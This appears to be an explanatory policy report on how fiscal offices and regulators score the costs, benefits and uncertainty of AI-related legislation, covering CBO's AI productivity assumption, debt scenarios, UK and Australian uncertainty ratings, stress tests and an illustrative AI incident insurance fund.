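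The state's economists put a dollar value on the cybercrime losses that the security rules might prevent, but they described the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, such as less discrimination, only in words. A break-even calculation could have given readers some sense of scale. If an unfair rejection for a job or loan cost someone $5,000 (an invented figure), the original rules would have had to prevent 167,000 such rejections to cover their first-year cost of $835 million.

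### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal put the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. The Commission estimated these costs for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000:

| Cost | Who pays | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | Developer | €6,000–€7,000 |
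| Checking that the system complies | Developer | €3,000–€7,500 |
| Human oversight | Organisation using the system | €5,000–€8,000 a year |

The developer's costs are 5 to 9 percent of the price. A study for the Commission had also calculated a cost of about €29,000, or 17 percent, for meeting the requirements. The difference depends largely on how much of the work, such as keeping records and testing data, companies would do without the law, which is the baseline problem that budget offices face.

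The total cost was more controversial. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had helped write the Commission's study, replied that this estimate misused its work. The 17 percent figure applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of all systems.

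The Commission described how AI systems could harm people's rights by discriminating or invading privacy, and compared how well different policies would prevent this, but it gave no monetary value for the harm avoided. Critics and supporters could therefore argue about whether the act would cost millions or billions of euros without any estimate of its benefits to compare with either total.

### Do missing numbers bias decisions?

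When officials can quantify a rule's costs but not its benefits, they may give the costs too much weight. Even so, agencies have often approved rules whose measured benefits were smaller than their measured costs. In 2014, the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, although the measured costs exceeded the measured benefits by about $200 million or more. The department cited benefits it could not express in dollars, including sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children.

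Such examples cannot show how often missing numbers stop a rule. Agencies publish an analysis of the rules they propose, but a rule that officials drop early because they can't show its benefits may leave no public record. Figures for finished rules are also incomplete. The 2023 OIRA figures that Stawasz cites, with benefits of at least $49 billion and costs of at most $19 billion, cover only rules with estimates of both.

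The bias is easier to see where a procedure turns numbers directly into limits. Under Executive Order 14192, benefits count as zero towards an agency's cost allowance, measurable or not. Courts can reinforce the bias. Sunstein writes that they seem to demand a high degree of quantification from financial regulators, whose rules are meant to prevent crises that nobody can predict. An agency may have a sound reason for a rule but lose in court because it hasn't measured the benefit, while the company challenging the rule can show what it would cost.

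Inventing a benefit figure would not necessarily help. Sunstein reports the view that some analyses of financial rules rest on a "pretense" to knowledge that regulators don't have. Farber's example is the prison rule, which valued preventing a rape at $310,000 to $480,000. Those figures imply that someone would accept an extra 1 in 100 chance of rape each year for about $4,000 more in pay, and Farber sees no reason to believe that.

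Errors in such figures can also be hard to notice. In the draft of his article, Sunstein suggests that easier parking could add $180 million to the benefits of rear-view cameras, at $30 for each of 60,000 cars. But $30 times 60,000 is $1.8 million, and a total of $180 million would require 6 million cars.

A break-even threshold has an advantage over an invented benefit because readers can see which judgement they are being asked to make, even if they disagree about it. Farber suggests that in the hardest cases, agencies could look to the statute for a presumption about whether to act, or leave the choice to accountable political leaders. Sunstein rejects a general presumption against regulation when the possible benefits are very large. He compares regulating in such cases to buying insurance, which people sensibly do without knowing the odds of a disaster.

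## What do budget projections assume about AI itself?

CBO scores a bill against a baseline that depends on a forecast of the economy. That forecast now includes a guess about how much AI will raise output, so AI can affect the score of a bill that never mentions it.

CBO projected in February 2026 that the unemployment rate would fall to 4.2 percent in 2032. If AI pushed it to 5.2 percent instead, about a quarter more people would be out of work, and a bill that makes unemployment benefits more generous could cost roughly a quarter more than its score. The score of a bill to change taxes on wages or profits would also be wrong if AI shifted income from one to the other.

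### From a description to a number

CBO published its first report on AI in December 2024, at the request of the House Budget Committee. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* (2024) describes how AI could change growth, jobs, wages and the distribution of income, and how those changes could affect the federal budget. The House Budget Committee (2024) called the analysis qualitative. CBO was uncertain about the size and timing of the effects, and about whether AI would raise or lower revenue and spending.

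Some of these effects move the budget in opposite directions. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way that draws partly on CBO's report, gives examples. Companies can deduct what they spend on AI, which lowers tax revenue at first. Later, AI could raise revenue by making workers more productive and better paid, or it could shift income from wages to profits, which the government taxes differently. Agencies might use AI to catch improper payments before they go out, but they would first have to pay for the systems, data and training.

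In its February 2026 baseline, CBO assumed that AI would add 0.1 percentage point a year to the growth of total factor productivity over the coming decade, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). Total factor productivity is the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. The assumption covers businesses outside farming, which make up about three quarters of the economy.

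Bove (2026) reported in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* that output would be 1 percent higher by 2036 than without AI. CBO's figures imply an economy of about $46 trillion that year, so the gain would be about $460 billion. If the government collected the share of output that CBO expects, the gain would add roughly $80 billion in revenue, compared with a projected deficit of $3.1 trillion.

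CBO based the assumption on "generative AI applications currently in production", according to Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*. It expected these tools to make businesses more efficient, but only gradually, because companies take years to work a new technology into their operations. CBO finished the forecast on December 3, 2025, so the 0.1 point reflects the spread of tools that existed by then. Dynan and her co-authors still treated that figure as CBO's current assumption in July 2026.

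CBO also acknowledged that AI might speed up the invention of new products, or might only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that the light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it, although output stayed higher afterward. The dynamo and the microscope raised growth for much longer because they led to further inventions. If AI's boost of 0.1 percentage point to annual growth stopped after ten years, output would stay about 1 percent higher. If it continued for thirty years, output would end up about 3 percent higher. CBO has not said publicly what it assumes after the first decade.

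### Is 0.1 point too much or too little?

A small error in this assumption would not matter much for the budget as a whole. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, uses CBO's sensitivity analysis, in which a lasting change of 0.1 percentage point in productivity growth moves ten-year deficits by about $300 billion. That is a little over 1 percent of the $24.4 trillion total in CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026).

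CSIS doubts that AI has raised productivity yet. Output per hour has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022, up from 1.3 percent before the pandemic. But through 2024, productivity growth did not pick up more in the industries most exposed to AI than in others, and CSIS attributes the increase mostly to companies shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. It warns that the government might have to borrow $2.2 trillion more over a decade if the gains prove temporary. By CSIS's ratio, productivity growth would have to change by about 0.7 percentage point to produce an error that large, which is seven times the effect CBO attributes to AI.

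Federal Reserve economists also found little effect so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes.

Douglas Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015 and wrote the July 2026 paper with Dynan and Sheiner, thinks the assumption is too low. He told the news service The Center Square that he would "put in a bigger boost from artificial intelligence", but added, "I don't think anybody can know". The weak evidence to date does not count heavily against his view, because CBO also expects most of the gains to come later.

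Outside estimates of AI's effect on the budget vary widely. At the low end, Gaudette and Moller applied CBO's rules of thumb to productivity projections from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. They estimated that AI would raise output by 1.9 percent and reduce federal debt by $435 billion by 2035. Their memo gives two figures for the reduction in the 2035 deficit, 0.3 percent of GDP in the main text and 0.1 percent in an endnote.

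The Budget Lab at Yale started from a survey of AI experts and economists. In the survey's middle case, AI would cut the 2035 deficit by 1.6 percent of GDP, or about $700 billion. The saving halved when the lab allowed for people leaving the labour force and for spending on displaced workers.

The Trump administration is more optimistic still, forecasting economic growth of 3.0 percent a year, compared with CBO's 1.8 percent, according to AEI. At the administration's rate, the economy after ten years would be about 12 percent larger than CBO projects. AI appears to be a significant part of the administration's reasoning, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), but the gap also reflects other disagreements.

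### Four scenarios for the next thirty years

Dynan and colleagues worked out what AI could do to federal debt if Congress changed nothing. In CBO's projections, debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. The scenarios add further effects of AI to those projections:

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
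| Everyone gains | 0.5 point a year | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 point a year | None | The richest fifth | 126% of GDP |
| Workers lose jobs and struggle to find new ones | 0.5 point a year | Unemployment up 1 point, labour force participation down 1 point | The richest fifth | 126% of GDP |
| Owners of capital gain and many jobs disappear for good | 1 point a year | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 points | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% of GDP |

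Debt falls further when inequality rises because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 percent for all households.

The third scenario has the same debt as the second because the economists assumed that other workers would make up for the lost labour, and left out extra spending on benefits for people without jobs. About 3 million people would be affected at any one time, so the real cost could be considerable.

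In the fourth scenario, productivity growth rises by twice as much, but debt is no lower because all the extra income goes to capital, which the government taxes lightly. The economists assumed that half of this income would come from new investments taxed at about 10 percent, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits taxed at 28 percent. That gives an average of 19 percent, which they lowered to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. If workers in the richest fifth shared in the gains, debt would fall to 81 percent of GDP, below today's level.

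### Why faster growth need not improve the budget

In the first scenario, debt ends up 39 points lower, and 30 of those points come from government spending that doesn't keep up with the economy. Another 7 come from the combined effects of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 come from extra tax revenue.

The law sets some of that lag. Social Security bases a retiree's first payment on past wages, but later increases follow prices. If AI made wages grow faster, retirees would fall further behind workers. The rest of the lag comes from how forecasters project the spending that Congress approves each year. In these scenarios, that spending rises only with inflation for the first ten years, and its share of GDP falls from 6.1 percent in 2025 to 4.5 percent three decades later.

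Congress would have to accept these changes for thirty years, and in the past it has tended not to. Spending on defence, other yearly appropriations and the smaller benefit programmes has shown no downward trend relative to GDP for decades, and neither has revenue. The economists therefore call the projected improvement "at least partly illusory".

New spending could use up the rest. A universal basic income of $15,000 a year for each person would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. Bove (2026) reports in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* that, even without new programmes, AI could raise costs by helping people live longer or starting an arms race. Elmendorf told The Center Square that AI could improve the budget "if no actions are taken to respond to the disruptions", but he neither expects nor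 recommends such inaction.

### Policy as insurance

Dynan and colleagues did not assign probabilities to their scenarios, because they thought doing so would be extremely difficult. Without probabilities, CBO could not average the scenarios into an expected value or draw a fan chart from them.

They suggest that Congress could treat policy as insurance, starting small programmes now that would be useful in several scenarios and expanding them if the worse scenarios occur. Elmendorf prefers to revive Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave training and wage support to people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, and to open it to people who lose jobs for any reason. Officials would then not have to decide whether AI was the cause. In 2021 the programme served 107,454 workers with $633.6 million, or about $5,900 each. At that rate, helping the 3 million people in the third scenario would cost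 about $18 billion a year.

The main argument for acting early is that Congress tends to be slow. When Chinese imports destroyed manufacturing jobs in the 2000s, much of the policy debate came after the damage had become entrenched. But programmes that start before anyone needs them may waste money, and generous benefits can discourage people from looking for work. The economists think insurance might not cost much, but they did not estimate the cost.

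Congress could also write a trigger into law, so that help would begin only if unemployment stayed above a set level. CBO could treat such a law as a one-sided bet and use probability scoring, since it has long records of unemployment. But those records come mostly from ordinary recessions, so estimates based on them might understate the probability of lasting job losses caused by AI.

### What a dynamic score would need

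Dynamic scoring adds the budget effects of a larger or smaller economy to a conventional score, so it might seem to be a way to count AI's economic effects. CBO made a dynamic estimate for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 law that almost included the moratorium on state AI laws. It estimated that the law would add $4.7 trillion to deficits from 2026 to 2035, counting economic changes and interest on the extra debt, both of which a conventional score leaves out.

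In a working paper, CBO (2026) explains how it did this. For each provision, analysts identified how it would affect the economy and turned that into inputs for their models. In the short term, the main effect is on demand:

change in output = direct change in demand × demand multiplier

CBO's central estimate of the multiplier is 1.15 over the first year, with a range from 0.38 to 1.90. If the government bought $10 billion of goods, output would rise by about $11.5 billion in total over that year, though the increase could be from $3.8 billion to $19 billion. CBO could use this equation for an AI bill that spent money, but the estimated effect would be the same for $10 billion spent on AI data centres as for $10 billion spent on roads.

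Over longer periods, output depends on the supply of labour, the stock of capital and total factor productivity. Most of what is special about AI would come in through productivity, and the analyst would have to follow a chain:

text of the bill → pace of AI development and use → productivity → output → revenue, spending and interest

CBO has models for the later steps, and it could use its rule of thumb that 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth is worth about $300 billion over ten years, but the first step is the obstacle. For the 2025 law, CBO could estimate how immigration enforcement would change the number of scientists and engineers in the country. It has no similar quantity to estimate for a bill like S. 3312, which would have required tests of some AI systems. Testing might slow AI down by delaying new products, or it might speed up adoption by giving hospitals and banks more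 reason to trust AI systems. Before estimating the size of the net effect, an analyst would need evidence on which of the two was larger, for example from industries that had adopted similar rules at different times.

A guess would be risky because even tiny effects on productivity are worth so much. CBO expected H.R. 5351, the bill on AI education, to lead to $4.9 billion of spending. By the rule of thumb, raising productivity growth by just under 0.002 percentage points a year for ten years would be enough for the bill to pay for itself. Economic data couldn't reveal a change that small, so nobody could disprove a claim by the bill's sponsors that it was free.

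Dynamic scoring would also do little to reveal tail risks. CBO (2026) sets its economic projections in the middle of the range of likely outcomes. If a bill removed a 1 percent chance that an AI disaster would shrink the economy, the middle of that range would hardly move, so the bill's score would hardly change.

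## Which tools do other fiscal offices use to report uncertainty?

Some fiscal offices outside the United States publish a single figure for each measure, as CBO does, and tell readers how far to trust it. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the country's official budget forecasts since 2010, also lists possible costs it has not put a figure on and tests its forecasts against bad outcomes.

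### Uncertainty ratings in the UK

In Britain, government departments first estimate what a tax or spending measure will cost or raise. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) questions the departments' analysts and certifies the estimate, called a costing, if it finds it reasonable and central. Since December 2014 the OBR has also rated the uncertainty of each certified costing on a six-step scale from "low" to "very high". Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2014), which introduced the ratings, calls them subjective.

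The rating depends on the data, the modelling and how people might respond. Chote (2014), in *Recognising uncertainty*, a talk he gave as the OBR's chairman, sets out criteria for every step. Three of the six steps look like this:

| | Low | Medium | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | High quality | Incomplete, but from good outside sources | Very little, and of poor quality |
| Modelling | Straightforward, with few or no sensitive assumptions | Some challenges, such as producing an up-to-date baseline | Many stages, or results that depend heavily on assumptions nobody can verify |
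| Behaviour | Stable and predictable | Considerable changes, or dependent on outside factors | No information |

Analysts also decide how much each criterion matters for each measure. When the government exempted children from Air Passenger Duty, a tax on flights, analysts gave the most weight to data and the least to modelling, and rated the costing's overall uncertainty medium-low.

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), from October, lists seven new measures with a "high" uncertainty rating. Together they would reduce borrowing by about £1.8 billion a year from 2029–30 to 2031–32, roughly a quarter of what the OBR expects from all the new measures. The largest would make foreign governments' investment and pension funds pay more UK tax. The OBR expected it to raise £688 million in 2029–30, after subtracting a large amount for funds that would rearrange their assets to avoid the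 tax. It rated the costing "high" because the government has little data on the funds' assets and the funds' response is hard to predict.

A new technology would often score badly on data and behaviour, so a subsidy for one would probably get a high uncertainty rating. But the rating doesn't change the costing, which the OBR treats as a median. Johal and Sousa (2016), in *Anti-avoidance costings*, explain that whatever the rating, a measure has a 50 percent chance of costing more than estimated and a 50 percent chance of costing less. For the invented bill on AI tools in veterans' hospitals, readers would see the median of $10 million, perhaps with a "very high" rating, but not the possible $1 billion cost.

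### Do highly rated costings miss by more?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether costings with higher uncertainty ratings have larger errors. The nearest evidence comes from measures against tax avoidance, which usually get high ratings because they target people who are already changing their behaviour to pay less tax. In the four budget statements from December 2014 to November 2015, between 67 and 89 percent of these measures got one of the three highest ratings, compared with 20 to 45 percent of other measures.

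Johal and Sousa, two OBR economists, checked 59 measures against tax avoidance, evasion and error from 2010 to 2015. Most raised within £50 million a year of the original estimate, but more fell short of it than exceeded it. The largest shortfall came from an agreement to tax British residents' assets in Switzerland. The OBR had warned that there was little hard information about the size of those assets.

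Some other measures raised more than forecast. In 2012 the government introduced new charges on homes that people owned through companies. The original costing was £270 million, but the OBR's *Evaluation of anti-avoidance measures* puts the revenue at about £900 million over the forecast period. The original costing was based on far too few such homes and too low a value for them.

A later review, the OBR's *Evaluation of HMRC anti-avoidance and operational measures*, grouped 19 measures into six categories, five of which fell short of expectations by 15 to 65 percent. These shortfalls are not typical, because the OBR chose most of the measures knowing that their costings were wrong. Of the more than 80 measures it had evaluated by then, about as many did better than expected as did worse, but among those with the largest expected revenue, more fell short than did better.

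The OBR's *Autumn Statement 2016 policy decisions* (2016) stresses that a costing rated highly uncertain has risks on both sides, but for the biggest measures the risks seem to have been mostly on one side. The OBR looked for a common cause that it could correct in future costings, but it found a different explanation for each measure and concluded that no simple adjustment would remove the bias.

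To find out whether the ratings predict errors, researchers would need to check low-rated costings too. They could draw a sample from each rating level in the public database described in the OBR's *Policy costings*, and compare errors as a percentage of the original figure. Many measures would still be hard to check because, once a policy takes effect, its revenue becomes part of general tax receipts and the OBR usually stops estimating it separately. For some of the 59 measures, Johal and Sousa had to rely on tax officials' judgement of whether the policy had worked.

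The House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the OBR to report whether anti-avoidance measures had raised the money expected. After the autumn 2024 budget, the OBR's chairman told the same committee that about half of the revenue from the tax rises was "quite uncertain" (Uhlig, *OBR chair warns half of Budget tax revenues 'are quite uncertain'*). The OBR uses its judgements of uncertainty to help decide which old costings to review.

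None of this shows that a rating has changed a vote. Chote pointed out that the British government has more power over the budget relative to Parliament, and that the OBR exists to keep political wishful thinking out of the forecasts, whereas CBO helps legislators consider options. The OBR's ratings describe a budget that ministers have already settled, while a rating on a CBO estimate would reach members of Congress when they could still amend the bill.

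### Reliability statements in Australia

Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) costs proposals for members of parliament. Its *Reliability of policy costings* (2016) says that the PBO gave every costing a reliability rating at the time, and that the OBR had adopted the PBO's approach. A later information paper, Parliamentary Budget Office (2017, updated 2022), instead describes a written statement in the overview of each costing that gives the main reasons the actual result could differ from the estimate.

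Analysts consider the quality of the data and assumptions, as the OBR does, and how much the tax or programme normally varies from year to year. Capital gains tax revenue, for example, rises and falls with asset prices, so even excellent records would not make it easy to forecast.

The size of the policy change also matters. The office gives the example of halving the rate at which Australia's pension shrinks as a person's assets grow. People who were too wealthy for a pension would become eligible, but the pension system has no records on them, so analysts would have to use less reliable data. Estimates for a new technology have the same weakness when they depend on people or companies that have never used it.

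The office also gives fewer significant figures when an estimate is less certain. Under this practice, Texas's fiscal note on HB 149 might have listed $25 million or even $20 million instead of $24,937,448. Readers can see the uncertainty in a rounded number without reading the explanation, but rounding can't show that an estimate of zero is uncertain.

Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office adds a sentence or two to a costing about effects on the wider economy that could be important but that analysts cannot estimate, according to Austaxpolicy's *Parliamentary Budget Office costings*. It would consider including a figure only if it had compelling evidence of the effect's direction, size and timing. The statements are meant to alert people who use the costing to these effects, but the office's description of them does not show whether anyone has changed a proposal as a result.

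### Costs with a line but no figure

A contingent liability is a payment that a government must make only if a specified event happens. Chote explained that the UK's public accounts include such a liability if the chance of payment is more than negligible but below 50 percent. When officials can estimate the amount, they add it to a total, which was £87.9 billion in 2012–13. When they can't, they describe the commitment in a separate list of "non-quantifiable" liabilities.

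That year's list included legal claims, risks from civil nuclear sites, the cost of restoring the land if the Channel Tunnel closed, and the Treasury's promise to back insurance against terrorism. Unlike CBO's score for terrorism insurance, the British list gave no amount, but it did show that the government had taken on the risk. Australia's budget papers also list contingent liabilities that officials cannot quantify, and New Zealand's Treasury publishes a list of "specific fiscal risks" with its forecasts.

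A list like this has no effect on budget limits and does little to help readers tell large risks from small ones. The Channel Tunnel, for example, appears beside nuclear sites, with nothing to show which could cost more.

The OBR can also list a policy without estimating its cost if the government has announced it but not settled it. By law, the OBR's forecast may include only current policy. When ministers announce an ambition, the OBR asks the Treasury whether it is firm policy. If it is not, the OBR records it as a risk and adds it to a public database. In October 2026, for example, the government intended to create a National Care Service in England but had not designed it. The OBR left the cost out of its forecast but cited an estimate by the Health Foundation, a charity, that social care reforms could cost between £3.5 billion and £17 billion a year, depending on how generous they were.

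The OBR sometimes gives the direction of an effect without its size. It concluded that a 2025 law on employment rights would probably reduce the economy's capacity, mainly by raising companies' costs and making it harder to adjust their workforce. But it had no clear evidence that the effect exceeded 0.1 percent, its threshold for changing the forecast, so it made no adjustment. In a British economy of roughly £3 trillion, an effect just under the threshold could be worth almost £3 billion a year. The forecast is the same as if the law had no effect, but readers of the text learn that the OBR expects harm and will look at the question again.

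A fiscal office can also use words to warn about a risk that a favourable costing doesn't show. The government plans to guarantee another £40 billion of loans and other finance for foreign buyers of British exports. The OBR expects this to reduce borrowing by £0.2 billion a year, but adds that the guarantees materially increase the government's exposure to geopolitical risk.

### Stress tests and scenarios

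In a stress test, an office changes one or more assumptions to see how much worse the budget could get. The OBR's October 2026 forecast includes several:

| Change in assumptions | Effect on the UK budget |
|---|---|
| Energy prices peak higher and stay high for longer | Borrowing £17 billion higher in 2027–28 |
| Energy prices are lower | Borrowing £12 billion lower in 2027–28 |
| Interest rates are 1 percentage point higher | Debt interest £16 billion higher |
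| Productivity growth is 0.5 point lower | Borrowing up to £40 billion higher |
| Productivity growth is 0.5 point higher | Borrowing up to £50 billion lower |

The productivity rows show roughly how faster or slower gains from AI would affect the budget. They are less useful if AI raises productivity but also puts people out of work or shifts income to the owners of capital. To model those effects, an office would need a scenario that changes several variables at once, as Dynan and colleagues did for the United States.

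The OBR also asks how wrong its forecast would have to be for the government to miss its targets. In December 2014 it expected the government to beat its main target for 2019–20 by 2.3 percent of GDP. In its sensitivity table, every 1 percent reduction in the economy's capacity took 0.7 point off that margin:

2.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 3.3

The government would therefore miss the target if capacity turned out to be about 3.3 percent lower than forecast. This works like the break-even analysis that regulators use, and readers can compare the 3.3 percent threshold with past errors. Based on those errors, the OBR put the chance of meeting the target at 80 percent. This probability rests on the assumption that future errors will resemble past ones, which is a weak assumption when a technology is changing the economy.

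The OBR looks further ahead in regular reports on fiscal risks. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025) covers risks from sudden shocks, long-term trends and government policy. The 2026 edition includes projections for the "triple lock", the rule that raises the state pension each year by earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. The OBR projected that public debt would reach 300 percent of GDP by 2075 under this rule, or 260 percent if pensions rose only with earnings.

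The triple lock resembles a one-sided bet because pensions gain from high earnings growth in some years and high inflation in others. If prices rise by 5 percent one year while earnings stay flat, and the reverse happens the next year, earnings and prices each end up 5 percent higher, but the pension ends up more than 10 percent higher.

By October 2026 the government had announced a new rule for 2030 onwards. Pensions will still rise by at least inflation or 2.5 percent, but they won't also have to match earnings growth if they are already ahead of earnings. The OBR tested the old rule, the new rule and an earnings-only rule on Britain's actual earnings and inflation from 1990 to 2025. Until 2007, earnings usually grew fastest, and all three rules gave similar pensions. The old and new rules gave the same increases from 2008 to 2014, then differed when earnings started to catch up.

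If the next 50 years resemble that period on average, the new rule would reduce the projected rise in debt by about 25 percent of GDP. But it has no effect on pension spending in the OBR's central forecast to 2031–32, so a five-year costing would have shown zero.

The OBR highlighted the cost of the triple lock in its risk reports before the government changed the rule. This is the best sign that a finance ministry has acted on one of these tools, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the reports led to the change.

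### Robust decision making

The OBR tested its three pension rules on one stretch of history, whereas analysts who use robust decision making test each policy in many possible futures, often thousands. Lempert, Popper and Bankes helped to develop the method at RAND for cases of deep uncertainty. Analysts first agree with decision-makers on what would count as failure. They then run each policy through a model with different combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and check whether a changed policy would avoid failing in them. They don't have to agree beforehand on how likely each future is.

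Take an invented bill that pays half the yearly cost of an AI diagnostic tool for any hospital that buys one. The country has 5,000 hospitals, and legislators don't want to spend more than $500 million a year. Nobody knows how many hospitals will buy the tool or what it will cost:

| Share of hospitals that buy | Price of $100,000 | Price of $400,000 | Price of $1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 million | $100 million | $400 million |
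| 30% | $75 million | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| 60% | $150 million | $600 million | $2.4 billion |
| 90% | $225 million | $900 million | $3.6 billion |

The bill fails in five of the twelve futures. In all five, hospitals spend more than $1 billion a year on the tool. Legislators could fix this by capping the subsidy at $100,000 per hospital. The most expensive case would then cost $450 million. But if the tool cost $1.6 million, the subsidy would cover only a sixteenth of the price and might persuade few hospitals to buy it, so analysts would need to test the new version for that kind of failure too.

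The analysts chose which prices and shares to test, so five failures out of twelve do not mean a 42 percent chance of failure. Another row of low shares would make the bill look safer. The $1 billion condition is the useful result, because legislators can ask experts whether it is plausible and watch for it after the bill passes.

A small office could make a table like this in a spreadsheet within a day. A full study would be much harder because analysts would need a model of how hospitals and software companies react to each other, evidence for the ranges, and time to discuss the results with legislators. An office with deadlines as short as Tennessee's could not do a full study for every bill, but between sessions it could build a few simple models for common types of bills, such as subsidies and software purchases.

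The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit, British guidance for government analysts, suggests calculating how many people would have to take up a policy for it to break even, which is useful when there is no single best estimate. The UK government's *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* includes an uncertainty log for transport projects, which new technology could make more or less worthwhile. A fiscal office could keep a similar log of the assumptions behind each bill, so that its analysts would not have to start again if a sponsor changed the text shortly before a vote.

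Even the simplest version requires someone to define failure, which in the hospital example is spending above $500 million a year. An analyst can calculate when the bill would cross that threshold, but legislators have to set it, and they may not want to commit to one before they vote.

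## What would a score that showed an AI bill's risks look like?

An invented bill makes it easier to compare the methods that budget offices and regulators use. Every input in the example, including the probabilities, is illustrative.

The bill pays for ten staff at $270,000 each, the amount CBO allowed for one NIST employee when it scored H.R. 9466. It lets an agency order audits of AI developers. It creates a fund that pays 80 percent of losses above $1 billion from an AI incident. The Treasury would have to make these payments without a further appropriation, so they would count as direct spending.

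Assume that there is at most one incident a year, and that an incident can have three sizes:

payment = 80% × (loss − $1 billion)

| Loss | Chance each year | Payment from the fund | Chance × payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | $0 | $0 |
| $3 billion | 2% | $1.6 billion | $32 million |
| $21 billion | 0.4% | $16 billion | $64 million |
| $101 billion | 0.1% | $80 billion | $80 million |
| Expected payment | | | $176 million a year |

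### From $27 million to $5 billion

The staff would cost $2.7 million a year, or $27 million over ten years before inflation. CBO would normally show only five years of this spending, because it is subject to appropriation, but a ten-year total is easier to compare with the fund. What happens when the fund is added depends on the method:

| Method | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Staff only | $27 million |
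| Staff and the fund's median payment | $27 million |
| Staff and the fund's expected payment | About $1.8 billion |
| The same, if the largest incident has a 0.02% chance each year | About $1.1 billion |
| The same, if the largest incident has a 0.5% chance each year | About $5.0 billion |
| Staff only, in a bill without the fund | $27 million |

The median payment is zero because the fund will probably pay nothing in ten years. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of ten years without a payment is 0.975 to the tenth power, or 78 percent, which leaves a 22 percent chance of at least one payment. On average, the fund would pay once in 40 years, whereas CBO expected the rail-spill fund to handle about 80 incidents a year.

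Under CBO's method for one-sided bets, the bill should score at about $1.8 billion. CBO's 2014 estimate for terrorism insurance explained that an expected value can be thought of as the insurance premium the government would have to charge to cover its expected losses. By that reasoning, the invented bill would provide free insurance worth $176 million a year. But CBO took its terrorism probabilities from insurers' models. If its analysts found no AI probabilities they could defend, they might report only the $27 million and describe the fund in words.

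One objection is that $1.8 billion is too precise. Nearly half of it comes from the $101 billion incident, whose probability analysts would know least about. Raising that probability from 0.02 percent to 0.5 percent increases the expected payment from $112 million to $496 million a year, and nobody could prove either figure wrong. An office could partly answer this objection by giving the total as a rounded range, "roughly $1 billion to $5 billion". The objection also applies to the $27 million, which is the right expected cost only if the chance of an incident is zero.

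An office could work out some of the bill's possible costs from its text and publish them without estimating any probabilities. A $101 billion loss would cost the Treasury $80 billion. The bill sets no upper limit, so a $501 billion loss would cost $400 billion.

Deleting the fund would bring the expected cost back down to $27 million, but it would not make the incidents less likely or smaller. The losses would fall on victims and insurers, or on the government if a later Congress decided to help. Congressional drafters have good reason to make changes that lower a bill's score. One told Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman, "In tax and spending programs you live and die by the score." Their research, cited in *Broken Budgeting* (Sarin 2026), found that drafters routinely rewrite bills to reach a budget target.

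### Reporting an optional power as "if used, then this cost"

The invented bill says that the agency "may" order audits. CBO would have to predict how many it would order, as it did when it assumed one contract a year under each pilot programme in S. 4495. A conditional estimate gives the price of using the power instead. Assume that an audit costs $2 million and that the developer pays:

- If the agency orders yearly audits of 25 developers, they pay $50 million a year.
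- If it orders none, they pay nothing.
- If it audits more than 107 developers a year, the total passes $214 million, the 2026 threshold for a costly private-sector mandate.

CBO has already written one estimate partly in this form. The surcharges in the 2014 terrorism insurance bill would have applied only after an attack, so CBO wrote that the cost to the private sector would exceed the mandate threshold "in each year policyholders pay a surcharge". This wording let CBO tell readers what would happen if surcharges applied without predicting when they would.

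In the same estimate, CBO assumed that the Treasury would not use its power to recover more than the law required. A conditional line would have shown how much money depended on that assumption.

The weakness of such lines is that an analyst can pick any condition. Opponents of the audits could ask for the cost of auditing 1,000 developers, which is $2 billion a year, even if only a few dozen companies train advanced models. The office would do better to put its own prediction, with an explanation, beside the conditional figures. The budget rules would require the prediction anyway if the optional power affected direct spending.

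### What the audits would have to achieve

The audits cost developers $50 million a year, and the score has no line for what they prevent. A break-even test can supply one. It uses the whole loss from each incident, because society bears all of it, whoever pays:

2% × $3 billion + 0.4% × $21 billion + 0.1% × $101 billion = $245 million a year

$50 million ÷ $245 million = about 20 percent

The audits are therefore worth their cost if they prevent about a fifth of expected losses, which is not the same as a fifth of incidents. Four out of five incidents in the example are small, and audits that prevented all of them would save $60 million a year, only slightly more than the audits cost. Audits that prevented half of the largest incidents and no others would save about $50 million a year, even though they would prevent only one incident every 2,000 years.

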